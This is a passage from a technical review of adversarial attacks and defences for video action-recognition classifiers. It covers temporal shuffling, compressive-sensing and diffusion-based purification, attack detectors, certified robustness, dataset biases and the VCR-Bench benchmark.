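Another defence takes less compute because it changes the order of the frames without changing the model's weights. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, based it on the observation that action recognition models rely on motion less than one might expect. They took 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that four models all classified correctly and replaced every frame in each video with copies of a single frame. The models still classified 62% to 69% of the videos correctly. Shuffling all the frames lowered accuracy less than removing the motion did.

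Perturbations were much more sensitive to frame order. I-FGSM at 4/255 reduced I3D's accuracy to 0.3%, but accuracy rose to 61.1% when the researchers repeated one attacked frame throughout the clip. A perturbation computed for one position in the clip is mostly ineffective at the others.

For I3D, the defence replaces each group of four frames with four consecutive frames that start up to three positions earlier or later. It classifies ten versions of the video shuffled this way and combines the results. Attackers who did not know about the shuffling had little success against I3D and SlowFast, but an attacker who did know defeated all four models.

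| Model | No attack | Unaware I-FGSM | Adaptive I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 94.1% | 0.6% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 89.1% | 2.6% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 70.3% | 6.2% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 37.6% | 1.1% |

The adaptive attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random shuffles of the frames before each step. A made-up classifier for videos of two one-pixel frames shows why this works. Its score is 3a − 2b − 0.48, where a is the first frame and b is the second. A positive score means the classifier gives the correct label. If both pixels are 0.5, the score is 0.02 in either order.

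With a budget of 0.03, an attacker unaware of the defence lowers the first pixel to 0.47 and raises the second to 0.53. The score falls to −0.13, so the undefended model gives the wrong label. Swapping the frames raises the score to 0.17. The average over both orders is 0.02 again, so the defence seems to have completely removed the attack's effect.

An adaptive attacker averages the gradient over both orders. The gradient is 3 and −2 in one order and −2 and 3 in the other, so the average is 0.5 for each pixel. Lowering both pixels to 0.47 makes the score −0.01 in either order, so shuffling no longer protects the model. The adaptive perturbation is much weaker against the undefended model, but it is strong enough to change the label.

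Adaptive versions of more restricted attacks reduced accuracy less. I3D kept 96.9% accuracy when the attacker could alter only one frame, and 59.2% when the attacker could only make the colours flicker. But an attacker who can edit the whole file has no reason to stay within these limits.

Image defences have often failed in the same way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on making gradients hard to use. Its attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more, even though the defences' inventors had tried to test them against adaptive attackers.

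### Compressing and rebuilding the video

Song, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, introduced SECVID, which rebuilds each frame before classification:

1. A small convolutional network turns the frame into a larger set of numbers, most of them close to zero.
2. K-means clustering replaces these values with the nearest of 1,024 typical patterns, which discards small variations.
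3. A second network reconstructs the frame from the patterns.

SECVID's networks learn from ordinary videos, so the defence needs neither adversarial examples nor changes to the classifier. Song and colleagues tested it on 3,911 adversarial videos that had fooled C3D or I3D, made with StyleFool, GEO-TRAP and U3D (which adds a universal pattern of smooth noise). SECVID restored the correct label for 79% to 100% of the videos, depending on the attack, model and dataset. Some of these combinations had few videos, and one of the 100% results comes from 51 videos.

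The defense modestly reduced accuracy on unaltered videos. On UCF101, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 73.7% for C3D and from 87.6% to 85.2% for I3D. On HMDB-51, it fell from 60.2% to 56.9% for C3D and from 62.5% to 60.3% for I3D. With the defense, C3D took 13.7 milliseconds per UCF101 video instead of 6.2.

SECVID also did much better than adversarial training in this comparison, but the adversarially trained I3D may hardly have learned to resist strong perturbations. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy on unaltered UCF101 videos by only 0.3 points, whereas Kinfu and Vidal's network lost at least 19 points when it trained on PGD perturbations of whole frames without a cleaning network.

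All 3,911 videos came from attacks on the unprotected classifiers. Song and colleagues also ran a test they call adaptive, in which a square of random noise covers 5% of each frame, and SECVID classified 72% to 89% of these videos correctly. But the paper doesn't describe an attack that computes gradients through the defence, which is the test that temporal shuffling failed.

K-means makes this harder because a small change to the input usually leaves the chosen pattern the same, so the gradient is zero. A standard way around this is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real defence but computes the gradient as if the defence had returned the video unchanged. This is a reasonable approximation for SECVID, whose output is meant to resemble its input. Running PGD with BPDA on the same two classifiers would be an obvious next experiment.

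### Cleaning with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic pictures or video. As a defence, it adds enough noise to hide the perturbation and then removes the noise, ideally leaving a clean input. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts this defence to video. It applies the noise predicted for the first frame to every frame, which keeps the frames consistent but loses some of the fine detail of the perturbation. While removing noise, it pushes the result away from the attacked video and uses optical flow to keep neighbouring frames consistent. The classifier then labels seven versions taken from different stages, and the method uses the most common label.

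The researchers tested adaptive attacks with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and ten PGD steps. The next table shows the accuracy of a non-local network on 101 UCF101 videos, one per class. For comparison, they ran DiffPure, an earlier diffusion defence for images, with the same video diffusion model.

| Attack | Temporal shuffling | DiffPure | VideoPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 94% | 96% |
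| PGD, unaware | 84.1% | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| PGD with BPDA | 12.9% | 72.3% | 100% |
| BPDA with EOT | 5.9% | 39.6% | 97.0% |
| PGD with DiffAttack | – | 65.4% | 89.1% |
| Temporal Translation, unaware | 12.9% | 72.3% | 55.4% |

The shuffling column shows the earlier failure recurring on another model and dataset. The VideoPure column is odd because the model was more accurate under the adaptive PGD attack than under the unaware one, or even with no attack. Knowing about a defence can't make the best available attack weaker, since the attacker can always ignore that knowledge, so the adaptive attack was probably a poor one. BPDA relies on the cleaned video resembling the attacked one, but VideoPure is designed to make them differ. DiffAttack, which estimates the gradient through the diffusion process more accurately, did more damage than BPDA.

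Jiang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 85.9% over the six attacks in this column, but an attacker would choose the most effective one. Temporal Translation, computed without knowledge of the defence, reduced accuracy to 55.4%, which is therefore an upper bound on this model's robust accuracy with VideoPure. Choosing the best attack for each video could lower it further. For SlowFast on UCF101, the lowest accuracy was 63.4%, with DiffAttack.

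VideoPure's design is another reason for caution, because Jiang and colleagues say its voting and optimisation steps are meant to trap an attacker's search in a local optimum. Many of the broken image defences also worked by making the search difficult, and failed when someone found a better search method. VideoPure may still remove some perturbations, but these results don't show how much of its robustness comes from removing them and how much from obstructing the search.

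### Detecting attacked videos

A detector only has to flag an attack, not recover the correct label. *AdvIT*, the 2019 detector for video, checks whether neighbouring frames are consistent. It uses optical flow to predict a frame from earlier ones, then compares the classifier's outputs for the predicted and real frames. A perturbation tends to lose its effect in the predicted frame, so a large difference suggests an attack.

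Two later comparisons found that this detection method often fails, even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. In Song and colleagues' tests, *AdvIT* caught only 9% to 31% of the adversarial videos and wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of clean ones. U3D and StyleFool make changes that are consistent over time, and the detector treats that consistency as a sign of a normal video.

*Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024) compared *AdvIT* with the paper's own detector, VLAD. VLAD runs a second model, CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP scores 32 frames against every action label, and VLAD averages the scores and turns them into probabilities. It then measures how far these probabilities are from the action recognition model's prediction. If that model predicts "archery" but CLIP matches the frames to "applying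 makeup", VLAD raises an alarm.

Mumcu and Yilmaz tested four attacks on four models with Kinetics-400 videos. The better version of VLAD treats the predicted action as certain, which makes disagreements stand out even when an attack leaves the model unsure. These are its AUC scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Attack | *AdvIT* | VLAD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.842–0.970 | 0.934–0.970 |
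| FGSM | 0.384–0.513 | 0.837–0.951 |
| One altered frame | 0.370–0.581 | 0.876–0.935 |
| Flicker | 0.252–0.540 | 0.870–0.906 |

VLAD is fast enough for live video, processing 78 frames a second on an old graphics card and 290 on a newer one. Its average AUC is 0.911, but the number of false alarms depends on the threshold the operator sets. If that threshold flagged 5% of clean videos, a platform with a million clean uploads a day would get 50,000 false alarms daily.

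The attackers knew everything about the action recognition model but didn't take VLAD into account, so this was not an adaptive test. Mumcu and Yilmaz acknowledge that an attack that fools both models could succeed. CLIP's weights are public, so an attacker could add a second term to the loss that moves CLIP's scores towards the same wrong label. The experiments with image surrogates suggest that one perturbation can affect both image and video networks, though they don't show whether it could make both predict the same label.

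### Guarantees

A certificate avoids the problem of choosing an attack, because it covers every perturbation up to a certain size. The most practical method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of the input with different random noise and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how large a change this label can withstand in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If the noise has standard deviation σ, no perturbation with an L2 size below

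R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change it. Here p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, p₂ is an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If only p₁ is known, the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). More noise can increase R, but it also makes the input harder to recognise. When Hwang and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.12 to videos that I3D had classified correctly, its accuracy fell to 43.1%, although they hadn't trained the model on noisy videos.

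*Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) applied smoothing to a 3D network trained on noisy UCF101 videos. The method took overlapping sections of 64 or 128 frames from each video, added noise, and either averaged the network's outputs or took their maximum. Both versions certified more videos than ordinary smoothing, and longer sections helped.

The number of noisy copies limits the size of these certificates. Because of memory limits, Joshi and colleagues used only 1,000 copies per video, compared with 100,000 per image. Even if all 1,000 get the same label, p₁ can't be certified above about 0.9886 at their failure probability of 0.001%. This caps R at about 2.3σ, or 0.57 for σ = 0.25, one of the noise levels in their image tests. With 100,000 copies, the cap would be about 3.7σ.

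An R of 0.57 is small for a video. Spread evenly over a C3D clip, it allows each value to change by 0.19 steps on the 0–255 scale, compared with eight steps under the usual budget. The guarantee is more useful against an attacker who changes only a small part of the clip. Certificates for images are small too. For ImageNet pictures at σ = 0.25, Joshi and colleagues report an average radius of 0.786, or about half a step per value at 224 × 224 pixels.

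The video certificates may also need a correction. The proof seems to assume that noise is added before the video is divided into sections, but the algorithm adds separate noise to each section. If a frame appears in four overlapping sections, a change to it appears four times, which doubles the change's total L2 size. The guaranteed radius for the original video could then be only half as large.

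As an alternative to smoothing, *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) computes bounds on how far a video's optical flow can change before a recurrent model's label changes. The bounds are on motion, so they can't be compared directly with a limit on pixel changes.

### How image defences compare

Image defences have been tested under common rules much more than video defences have. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that began in 2020, had evaluated more than 120 image models by 2021, mostly with AutoAttack. In Song and colleagues' overview of defences, only four of the twelve entries, including SECVID, were designed for video.

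The image models also have higher accuracy under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and image models from 2025 and 2026 may well do better. The highest AutoAttack score in the fast-training experiments on video was 46.15%, at the slightly larger budget of 10/255. These scores are not directly comparable, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and UCF101 has 101. Bartoldson and colleagues also had more training data, with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images plus generated ones, compared with the 9,537 videos in Kinfu and Vidal's adversarial training.

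RobustBench's original rules exclude defences that rely on random choices, have mostly zero gradients, or run an optimisation loop for each input, because testing them with standard attacks can greatly overestimate their robustness. The rule on random choices would exclude temporal shuffling, the rule on gradients would probably exclude SECVID, and the rule on optimisation loops would exclude VideoPure. The adversarially trained video models would qualify.

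## Test datasets and the first shared benchmark

Most attacks on action recognition have used videos from UCF101 or Kinetics-400, where the scene often reveals the action, so a successful attack may have disrupted how the model handles movement or only how it handles individual frames. Results from different papers were also hard to compare. VCR-Bench, which Plinskiy and colleagues released in 2026, runs many models, attacks and defences under the same conditions.

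### The videos behind the results

| Dataset | Videos | Actions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB-51 | 6,849 | 51 | Mostly films |
| UCF101 | 13,320 | 101 | YouTube |
| Kinetics-400 | About 306,000 | 400 | YouTube |
| Jester | 148,092 | 27 | Online workers filming their own hand gestures |
| Something-Something v2 | 220,847 | 174 | Online workers filming themselves handling objects |

Zhu and colleagues give these sizes for every dataset except Jester, whose size comes from *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos* (2017).

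UCF101 came out in 2012 and still appears in new attack papers, probably because anyone can download the whole collection as video files and it is small enough for quick experiments. Kinetics provides only links to its videos, so research groups end up testing on different data, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

UCF101 has also become easy. Soomro and colleagues reached 44.5% accuracy in 2012 with methods that predate deep networks for video, while *TSM* (2018) reports 95.9%. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017) reports far lower accuracy on Kinetics than on UCF101. But a harder dataset doesn't necessarily depend more on movement. Some of the hardest Kinetics actions involve eating, where the model has to tell whether a small, half-eaten item is a hotdog or a doughnut.

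Half of UCF101's 101 actions are sports, and another ten involve playing a musical instrument. Seeing a swimming pool or a violin therefore narrows down the action without motion.

### How many videos researchers attacked

| Study | Dataset | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2018 | UCF101 | 3,783 |
| Li and colleagues, 2018 | Jester | 14,787 |
| V-BAD, 2019 | UCF101, HMDB-51, Kinetics-400 | One per action (101, 51, 400) |
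| *Just One Moment*, 2020 | Kinetics-400 | 4,000 |
| Universal flicker, 2021 | Kinetics-400 | Up to 5,000 |
| Temporal Translation, 2021 | Kinetics-400, UCF101 | One per action (400, 101) |
| *SVASTIN*, 2024 | Kinetics-400, UCF101 | 400, 101 |
| *FeatureFool*, 2025 | UCF101 and two others | 100 from each |
| *USAD*, 2026 | UCF101 | 65 |
| VCR-Bench, 2026 | Kinetics-400 | 100 |

Wei, Zhu and Su also used UCF101 for their sparse attack, as did Inkawhich and colleagues for their attack on optical flow. Far fewer papers on video attacks use Something-Something v2, although Xia and colleagues used it for their printed texture.

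The number of test videos limits how small a difference between attacks a study can detect. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n videos, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one. At a success rate of 60%, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points for 101 videos, 2.4 for 400 and 0.8 for 4,000. One video per UCF101 action is therefore enough to distinguish a 95% success rate from 60%, but usually too few to distinguish 65% from 60%.

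Even the larger test sets can have few independent examples of each action. Li and colleagues' test set has 3,783 videos, but only about 37 per action, and their 84% success rate for hiding Apply Lipstick comes from that action's videos alone. UCF101 divides each action's videos into 25 groups, averaging 5.3 videos each. If the test set keeps groups whole, those roughly 37 videos come from about seven groups, each of which may show the same person or room throughout. Cutting the videos into many overlapping clips adds test cases but no new people or rooms. Jester has about 550 test videos per gesture, so the results there are more reliable.

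### What a single frame gives away

Given one frame of a UCF101 video, a network usually picks the correct action from the 101 classes. *Beyond Short Snippets* (2015) reports 73.3% accuracy for a single-frame network, and *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?* (Ilic, Pock and Wildes, 2022) reports 65.6% with a different network and training procedure.

Comparing two models that differ only in how they combine frames shows how much order and movement add. TSN, in the version below, classifies each frame separately and averages the scores, so putting the frames in a different order can't change its answer. TSM uses the same image network but passes some of each frame's features to the neighbouring frames, which adds no parameters. *TSM* gives these accuracies:

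| Dataset | Averaging frames (TSN) | Sharing features over time (TSM) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 91.7% | 95.9% | 4.2 |
| Kinetics-400 | 70.6% | 74.1% | 3.5 |
| HMDB-51 | 64.7% | 73.5% | 8.8 |
| Jester | 83.9% | 97.0% | 13.1 |
| Something-Something v2 | 30.4% | 61.7% | 31.3 |

*Temporal Interlacing Network* (2020) reports a similar pattern for the same two models, with gains of 2.5 points on UCF101, 13.9 on Jester and 27.2 on Something-Something v2. In *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos*, shuffling the frames during training made no difference on UCF101 but considerably reduced performance on Something-Something.

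Recognizing the gestures in Jester depends less on frame order than one might expect. A single frame gives 63.6% accuracy and averaging several gives about 84%, presumably because many gestures have distinctive hand shapes. On the first version of Something-Something, a single frame gives only 11.4%.

These comparisons involve separately trained models, so they don't show how much any one model relies on movement. Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes a Video a Video*, tested this on C3D, the target of many early attacks. C3D labelled 79% of 16-frame UCF101 clips correctly. When the researchers replaced each clip with 16 copies of one frame, accuracy fell to 54%.

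That 25-point drop overstates the role of movement, because a frozen clip is unlike anything in C3D's training data, and the chosen frame may miss something important. The researchers therefore made two changes:

1. They trained another network to turn one frame into a 16-frame clip that produces similar features in C3D. It invents plausible movement from the picture, without access to the real movement or the action label.
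2. They tried different frames from the clip and kept the one that gave C3D its most confident prediction.

With both changes, accuracy was within 6 points of the original. On Kinetics, the gap shrank from about 15 points to 5. The real movement contributed at most this much, since a better generator might narrow the gap further. Removing the real movement lowered accuracy by less than one point for about 40% of UCF101 actions and 35% of Kinetics actions. It had some of the smallest effects on actions such as Walking With Dog and some of the largest on actions such as Push Ups.

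UCF101 videos do contain useful movement, though. Ilic and colleagues turned every video into coloured noise that moves the way the original scene did. Any single frame is meaningless, so a single-frame network scored 1.1%, about the same as guessing. They also trained existing video models on the noise. The best, a version of the convolutional network X3D, reached 58.2%, compared with 81.5% on the ordinary videos. The transformer MViT reached 39.8%, compared with 82.9%.

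Ten volunteers identified 89.8% of the noise videos when choosing among five actions, while the best existing model identified 71.5%. A network that Ilic and colleagues designed to explicitly compute optical flow reached 90.8% on the same five actions and 73.9% on all 101. So for many UCF101 videos, either the picture or the movement would be enough to identify the action, and models trained on ordinary video can get most of their accuracy from the picture.

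### What the background gives away

The background often indicates which action a video shows. In *Human Action Recognition without Human* (2016), He, Shirakabe and colleagues blacked out the centre of every UCF101 frame, where the person usually is. Their two-stream model still classified 47.4% of the videos correctly, compared with 56.9% with only the centre visible and 84.3% with the whole frame. The mask covered a fixed area, so parts of some people probably remained visible. But the researchers didn't retrain the model on masked videos, so the black area itself may have lowered its accuracy.

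People can also use the background to recognize actions. In *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks* (2025), participants chose among five answers and were right for 98% of ordinary videos, 94% of videos showing only the body and 76% of videos showing only the background. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The background therefore gives a model useful information, but the model may rely on it too much when it conflicts with what the person is doing.

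In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) tested models on videos that place a person from a clip of one Kinetics action on the background of another. Slow-Only, a convolutional video network, gave the person's action for 11.7% of the videos and the background's action for 26.2%. InternVL3-78B, a large video-language model given five answers to choose from, did better but still chose the background's action slightly more often than the person's (48.4% to 45.7%). Giving an InternVL3 model more frames reduced this bias, but making the model larger didn't reduce the share of background answers.

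Removing the background altogether isn't a good remedy. When Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only on cut-out people from 50 Kinetics actions, the model followed the background in only 2.1% of the mixed videos, but its accuracy on ordinary videos fell from 49.9% to 23.5%.

### Whether an attack disturbs motion or appearance

An attack on UCF101 can show that small pixel changes fool a video classifier and measure how large they must be and how many queries it takes to find them, but it doesn't establish on its own that the model's handling of time was disrupted. Damaging the features that represent a swimming pool or a violin might be enough to change the label, even if the model's information about movement were intact. Perturbations computed on image models can also fool video classifiers, which suggests that appearance matters a lot.

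Li and colleagues' universal perturbations are consistent with this, since those for Jester changed more visibly over time than those for UCF101. The researchers suggest that C3D needs little temporal information for UCF101, so an attack doesn't have to disrupt much of it. But they studied only two Jester gestures, and for one of them a single repeated pattern worked almost as well as a changing one.

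Something-Something v2 offers a stricter test only if researchers leave out some of its 174 actions, since many of them also require recognising appearance. *The TIME Machine* (2026) measures how well a model can tell apart the actions in 14 pairs that differ in direction, such as moving something up and moving something down. A model that averages separate frames should score little better than 50% on such a pair, unless the frames hint at the direction.

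Nobody seems to have used these pairs to study attacks. It would be useful to train TSN and TSM on the full dataset and attack both. If an attack made TSM confuse up with down while TSN still recognised the moving object, that would be good evidence that the attack had affected motion specifically. If both models also failed to recognise the object, damage to appearance would be the simpler explanation.

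### Shared tests for image classifiers

Image researchers have had a standard test for defences since 2020, when Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers can't accidentally weaken the attacks when they test their own defences. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square regions of the image and uses only the model's output scores.

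AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail, which is stricter than averaging their success rates. Suppose that, out of ten images, one attack fools a model on images 1 to 6 and another on images 5 to 8. The average success rate is 50%, but together the attacks fool the model on eight images, so its robust accuracy is 20%.

The RobustBench leaderboard tests image defences mainly with AutoAttack, so researchers can compare a new defence with many earlier ones under the same attack and perturbation budget. For video, they have usually had to rerun the earlier defences to make this comparison.

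Software for attacking video classifiers existed before VCR-Bench. A demonstration for ART, a general toolkit for testing attacks and defences, uses FGSM at 8/255 to attack an I3D model on one basketball video from UCF101, changing the top label to throwing a discus. A second attack alters only one frame and changes the label to a tennis swing, but compressing the video restores the correct label. The demonstration is good for learning the tools, but testing one video doesn't measure how often an attack or defence works.

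Shared tests also existed for accidental damage to video. *Advancing robustness in visual perception* (UCF Center for Research in Computer Vision, 2025) describes versions of UCF101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400 with 90 kinds of disturbance.

### What VCR-Bench measures

VCR-Bench contains 30 video classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences. Plinskiy and colleagues believe it is the first open-source benchmark to cover ordinary accuracy, attacks and defences for video classification under one protocol. The benchmark fixes how a model samples frames, resizes them and combines clip scores. It also records the random seed, the size and visibility of the changes an attack makes to a video, the running time and the memory used. Other researchers can add a model or an attack without rewriting the rest of the benchmark.

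The published experiments use 100 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 videos. White-box attacks use a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 20 steps, and query-based attacks use 200 steps. The next table gives the average result over the attacks for each of the paper's 19 models.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 79.96% | 49.50% | 40.38% |
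| TSM | 63.09% | 54.91% | 28.45% |
| TSN | 67.84% | 58.41% | 28.21% |
| TPN | 63.12% | 59.63% | 25.48% |
| ONE-PEACE | 71.09% | 60.66% | 27.96% |
| Video Swin | 74.77% | 62.03% | 28.39% |
| TSM with non-local layers | 62.64% | 64.22% | 22.41% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.12% | 66.02% | 28.59% |
| TimeSformer | 75.18% | 66.06% | 25.52% |
| ILA | 79.64% | 66.17% | 26.95% |
| TANet | 60.55% | 67.03% | 19.96% |
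| MViTv2 | 75.66% | 67.57% | 24.54% |
| UniFormer | 76.51% | 68.37% | 24.20% |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.73% | 68.89% | 26.98% |
| VideoMAE | 76.70% | 69.06% | 23.73% |
| C2D | 66.93% | 69.21% | 20.61% |
| ActionCLIP | 66.91% | 72.38% | 18.48% |
| AMD | 77.75% | 72.55% | 21.34% |
| R(2+1)D | 46.96% | 76.92% | 10.84% |

C3D, I3D and SlowFast are in the software but not in this table. Most earlier attack studies used at least one of them, so the published results can't yet be compared directly with those studies.

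The averages also understate how vulnerable the models are to a well-chosen attack. Across all undefended models, I-FGSM succeeded on 93.0% of videos, while StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values, succeeded on 9.6%. Averaging the two gives about 51%, but an attacker with full access would use I-FGSM. The 14 attacks include Square Attack, which is one part of AutoAttack, but not AutoAttack itself.

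The table's caption describes the attacks as targeted, but robust accuracy in each row equals the accuracy without an attack multiplied by one minus the success rate, apart from rounding, as one would expect of untargeted attacks. The accuracies without an attack would also be whole percentages if every run had used the same 100 videos, but they are not. Some runs may have covered fewer videos or a different set.

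### Which differences between models are real

With 100 videos and a classifier that is about 75% accurate, an attack can be tested on about 75 correctly classified videos. A success rate near 60% then has a standard error of 5.7 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 8 points if the errors are independent.

The table averages results over several attacks, which reduces the error, but probably not by much if the same videos tend to resist every attack. Testing all the models on the same videos also makes comparisons between them more precise. The paper doesn't report results for each video, so readers can't work out how much these two effects help.

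Many of the rankings are therefore unresolved. Nine of the 19 models have success rates between 66.02% and 69.21%, and a different 100 videos could easily change their order. The 27-point gap between TAdaFormer and R(2+1)D is much too large to be due to sampling, but TAdaFormer's 5.4-point lead over TSM is less certain.

TAdaFormer's result may also depend on the limit on attack steps, which was 20 for white-box attacks. Attacks on TAdaFormer took an average of 18.86 steps, compared with 11 to 16 for most of the other models, so some of the failed attacks might have succeeded with more steps. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that a model can appear robust because an attack stopped too early. Running I-FGSM on TAdaFormer for 100 or 200 steps would be an easy way to check.

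Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that accuracy on ordinary videos doesn't explain robustness. The table supports this. The correlation between accuracy without an attack and attack success is about −0.15 across the 19 models, where −1 would mean that success always fell in step with rising accuracy. Even this weak link depends on R(2+1)D, which is both the least accurate model and the easiest to fool. Without it, the correlation is about +0.17. (Attack success is the better measure for this purpose, because robust accuracy is partly just accuracy without an attack.)

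Their other main conclusion, that robustness depends on how a model combines evidence over time, has less support. TSN has the third-lowest attack success rate even though it only averages scores from separate frames. Adding non-local layers, which let a model compare distant moments in the clip, raised the attack success rate against TSM by 9 points. TAdaFormer adapts its processing over time, but it differs from TSN in many other ways.

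Kinetics-400 is a poor dataset for testing how attacks affect temporal reasoning, since averaging frames works nearly as well there as modelling their order. Attacks have similar success rates against TSN, which does no temporal reasoning, and the more complicated models. This confirms that an attack on Kinetics can work without disturbing temporal reasoning. VCR-Bench now supports UCF101 and Something-Something v2, but its paper reports results only for Kinetics-400. Repeating the comparison on Something-Something v2 would be far more informative about the role of temporal reasoning.

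### How the defences did

The paper reports results for six of the ten defences, aggregated across the models. The figures below are robust accuracies under five of the seven attacks in that comparison. MI-FGSM is I-FGSM with momentum. The Korhonen and Zhang attacks come from research on fooling models that rate image quality. The version of Zhang's attack shown here uses LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look.

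| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Korhonen | StAdv | Zhang (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 7.8% | 9.2% | 67.0% | 3.8% |
| Rotating | 14.0% | 22.5% | 58.0% | 63.5% | 8.0% |
| Cropping and resizing | 9.2% | 16.1% | 56.0% | 71.4% | 6.8% |
| Flipping | 5.5% | 8.5% | 10.9% | 66.6% | 4.1% |
| Shuffling frames | 5.3% | 8.8% | 24.9% | 67.2% | 3.6% |
| Blurring | 5.2% | 9.5% | 34.7% | 61.8% | 4.4% |
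| Median over neighbouring frames | 3.8% | 4.8% | 8.7% | 61.8% | 2.9% |

Rotation worked best against I-FGSM, but the models still misclassified 86% of videos. Frame shuffling raised robust accuracy only from 5.2% to 5.3%, which agrees with Hwang and colleagues' finding that shuffling fails once the attacker accounts for it.

No defence in the table keeps more than 8.0% of videos correctly classified against its most damaging attack. Rotation raises robust accuracy from 9.2% to 58.0% against the Korhonen attack, but an attacker could switch to Zhang's LPIPS attack, which leaves only 8.0%.

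The results imply that rotation also lowers the models' accuracy on unattacked videos, from about 74% to about 69%. These figures come from dividing robust accuracy by one minus the attack success rate. Under StAdv with rotation, for example, robust accuracy was 63.5% and the attack success rate was 7.7%, and 63.5% divided by 0.923 is 68.8%. This drop explains why rotation lowers robust accuracy under StAdv even though the attack succeeds slightly less often.

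The real figures could be lower still. Plinskiy and colleagues say they use adaptive attacks where a defence allows it and mark the other cases as non-adaptive, but the published comparison doesn't mark any, so it is unclear which attackers knew about the defence. The comparison also omits StyleFool, BMTC and GEO-TRAP, which were developed for video and are in the software.

The four defences without published results are JPEG compression, randomised smoothing, VideoPure and FreqPure, a diffusion-based method for images. VideoPure is the most important omission, because its inventors reported much higher robust accuracy than any of the six defences with published results achieved, and the paper includes no independent test of it. None of the ten defences retrains the classifier, so VCR-Bench doesn't yet cover adversarial training. The software could treat an adversarially trained model as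 another classifier, so adding one would need no new kind of component.
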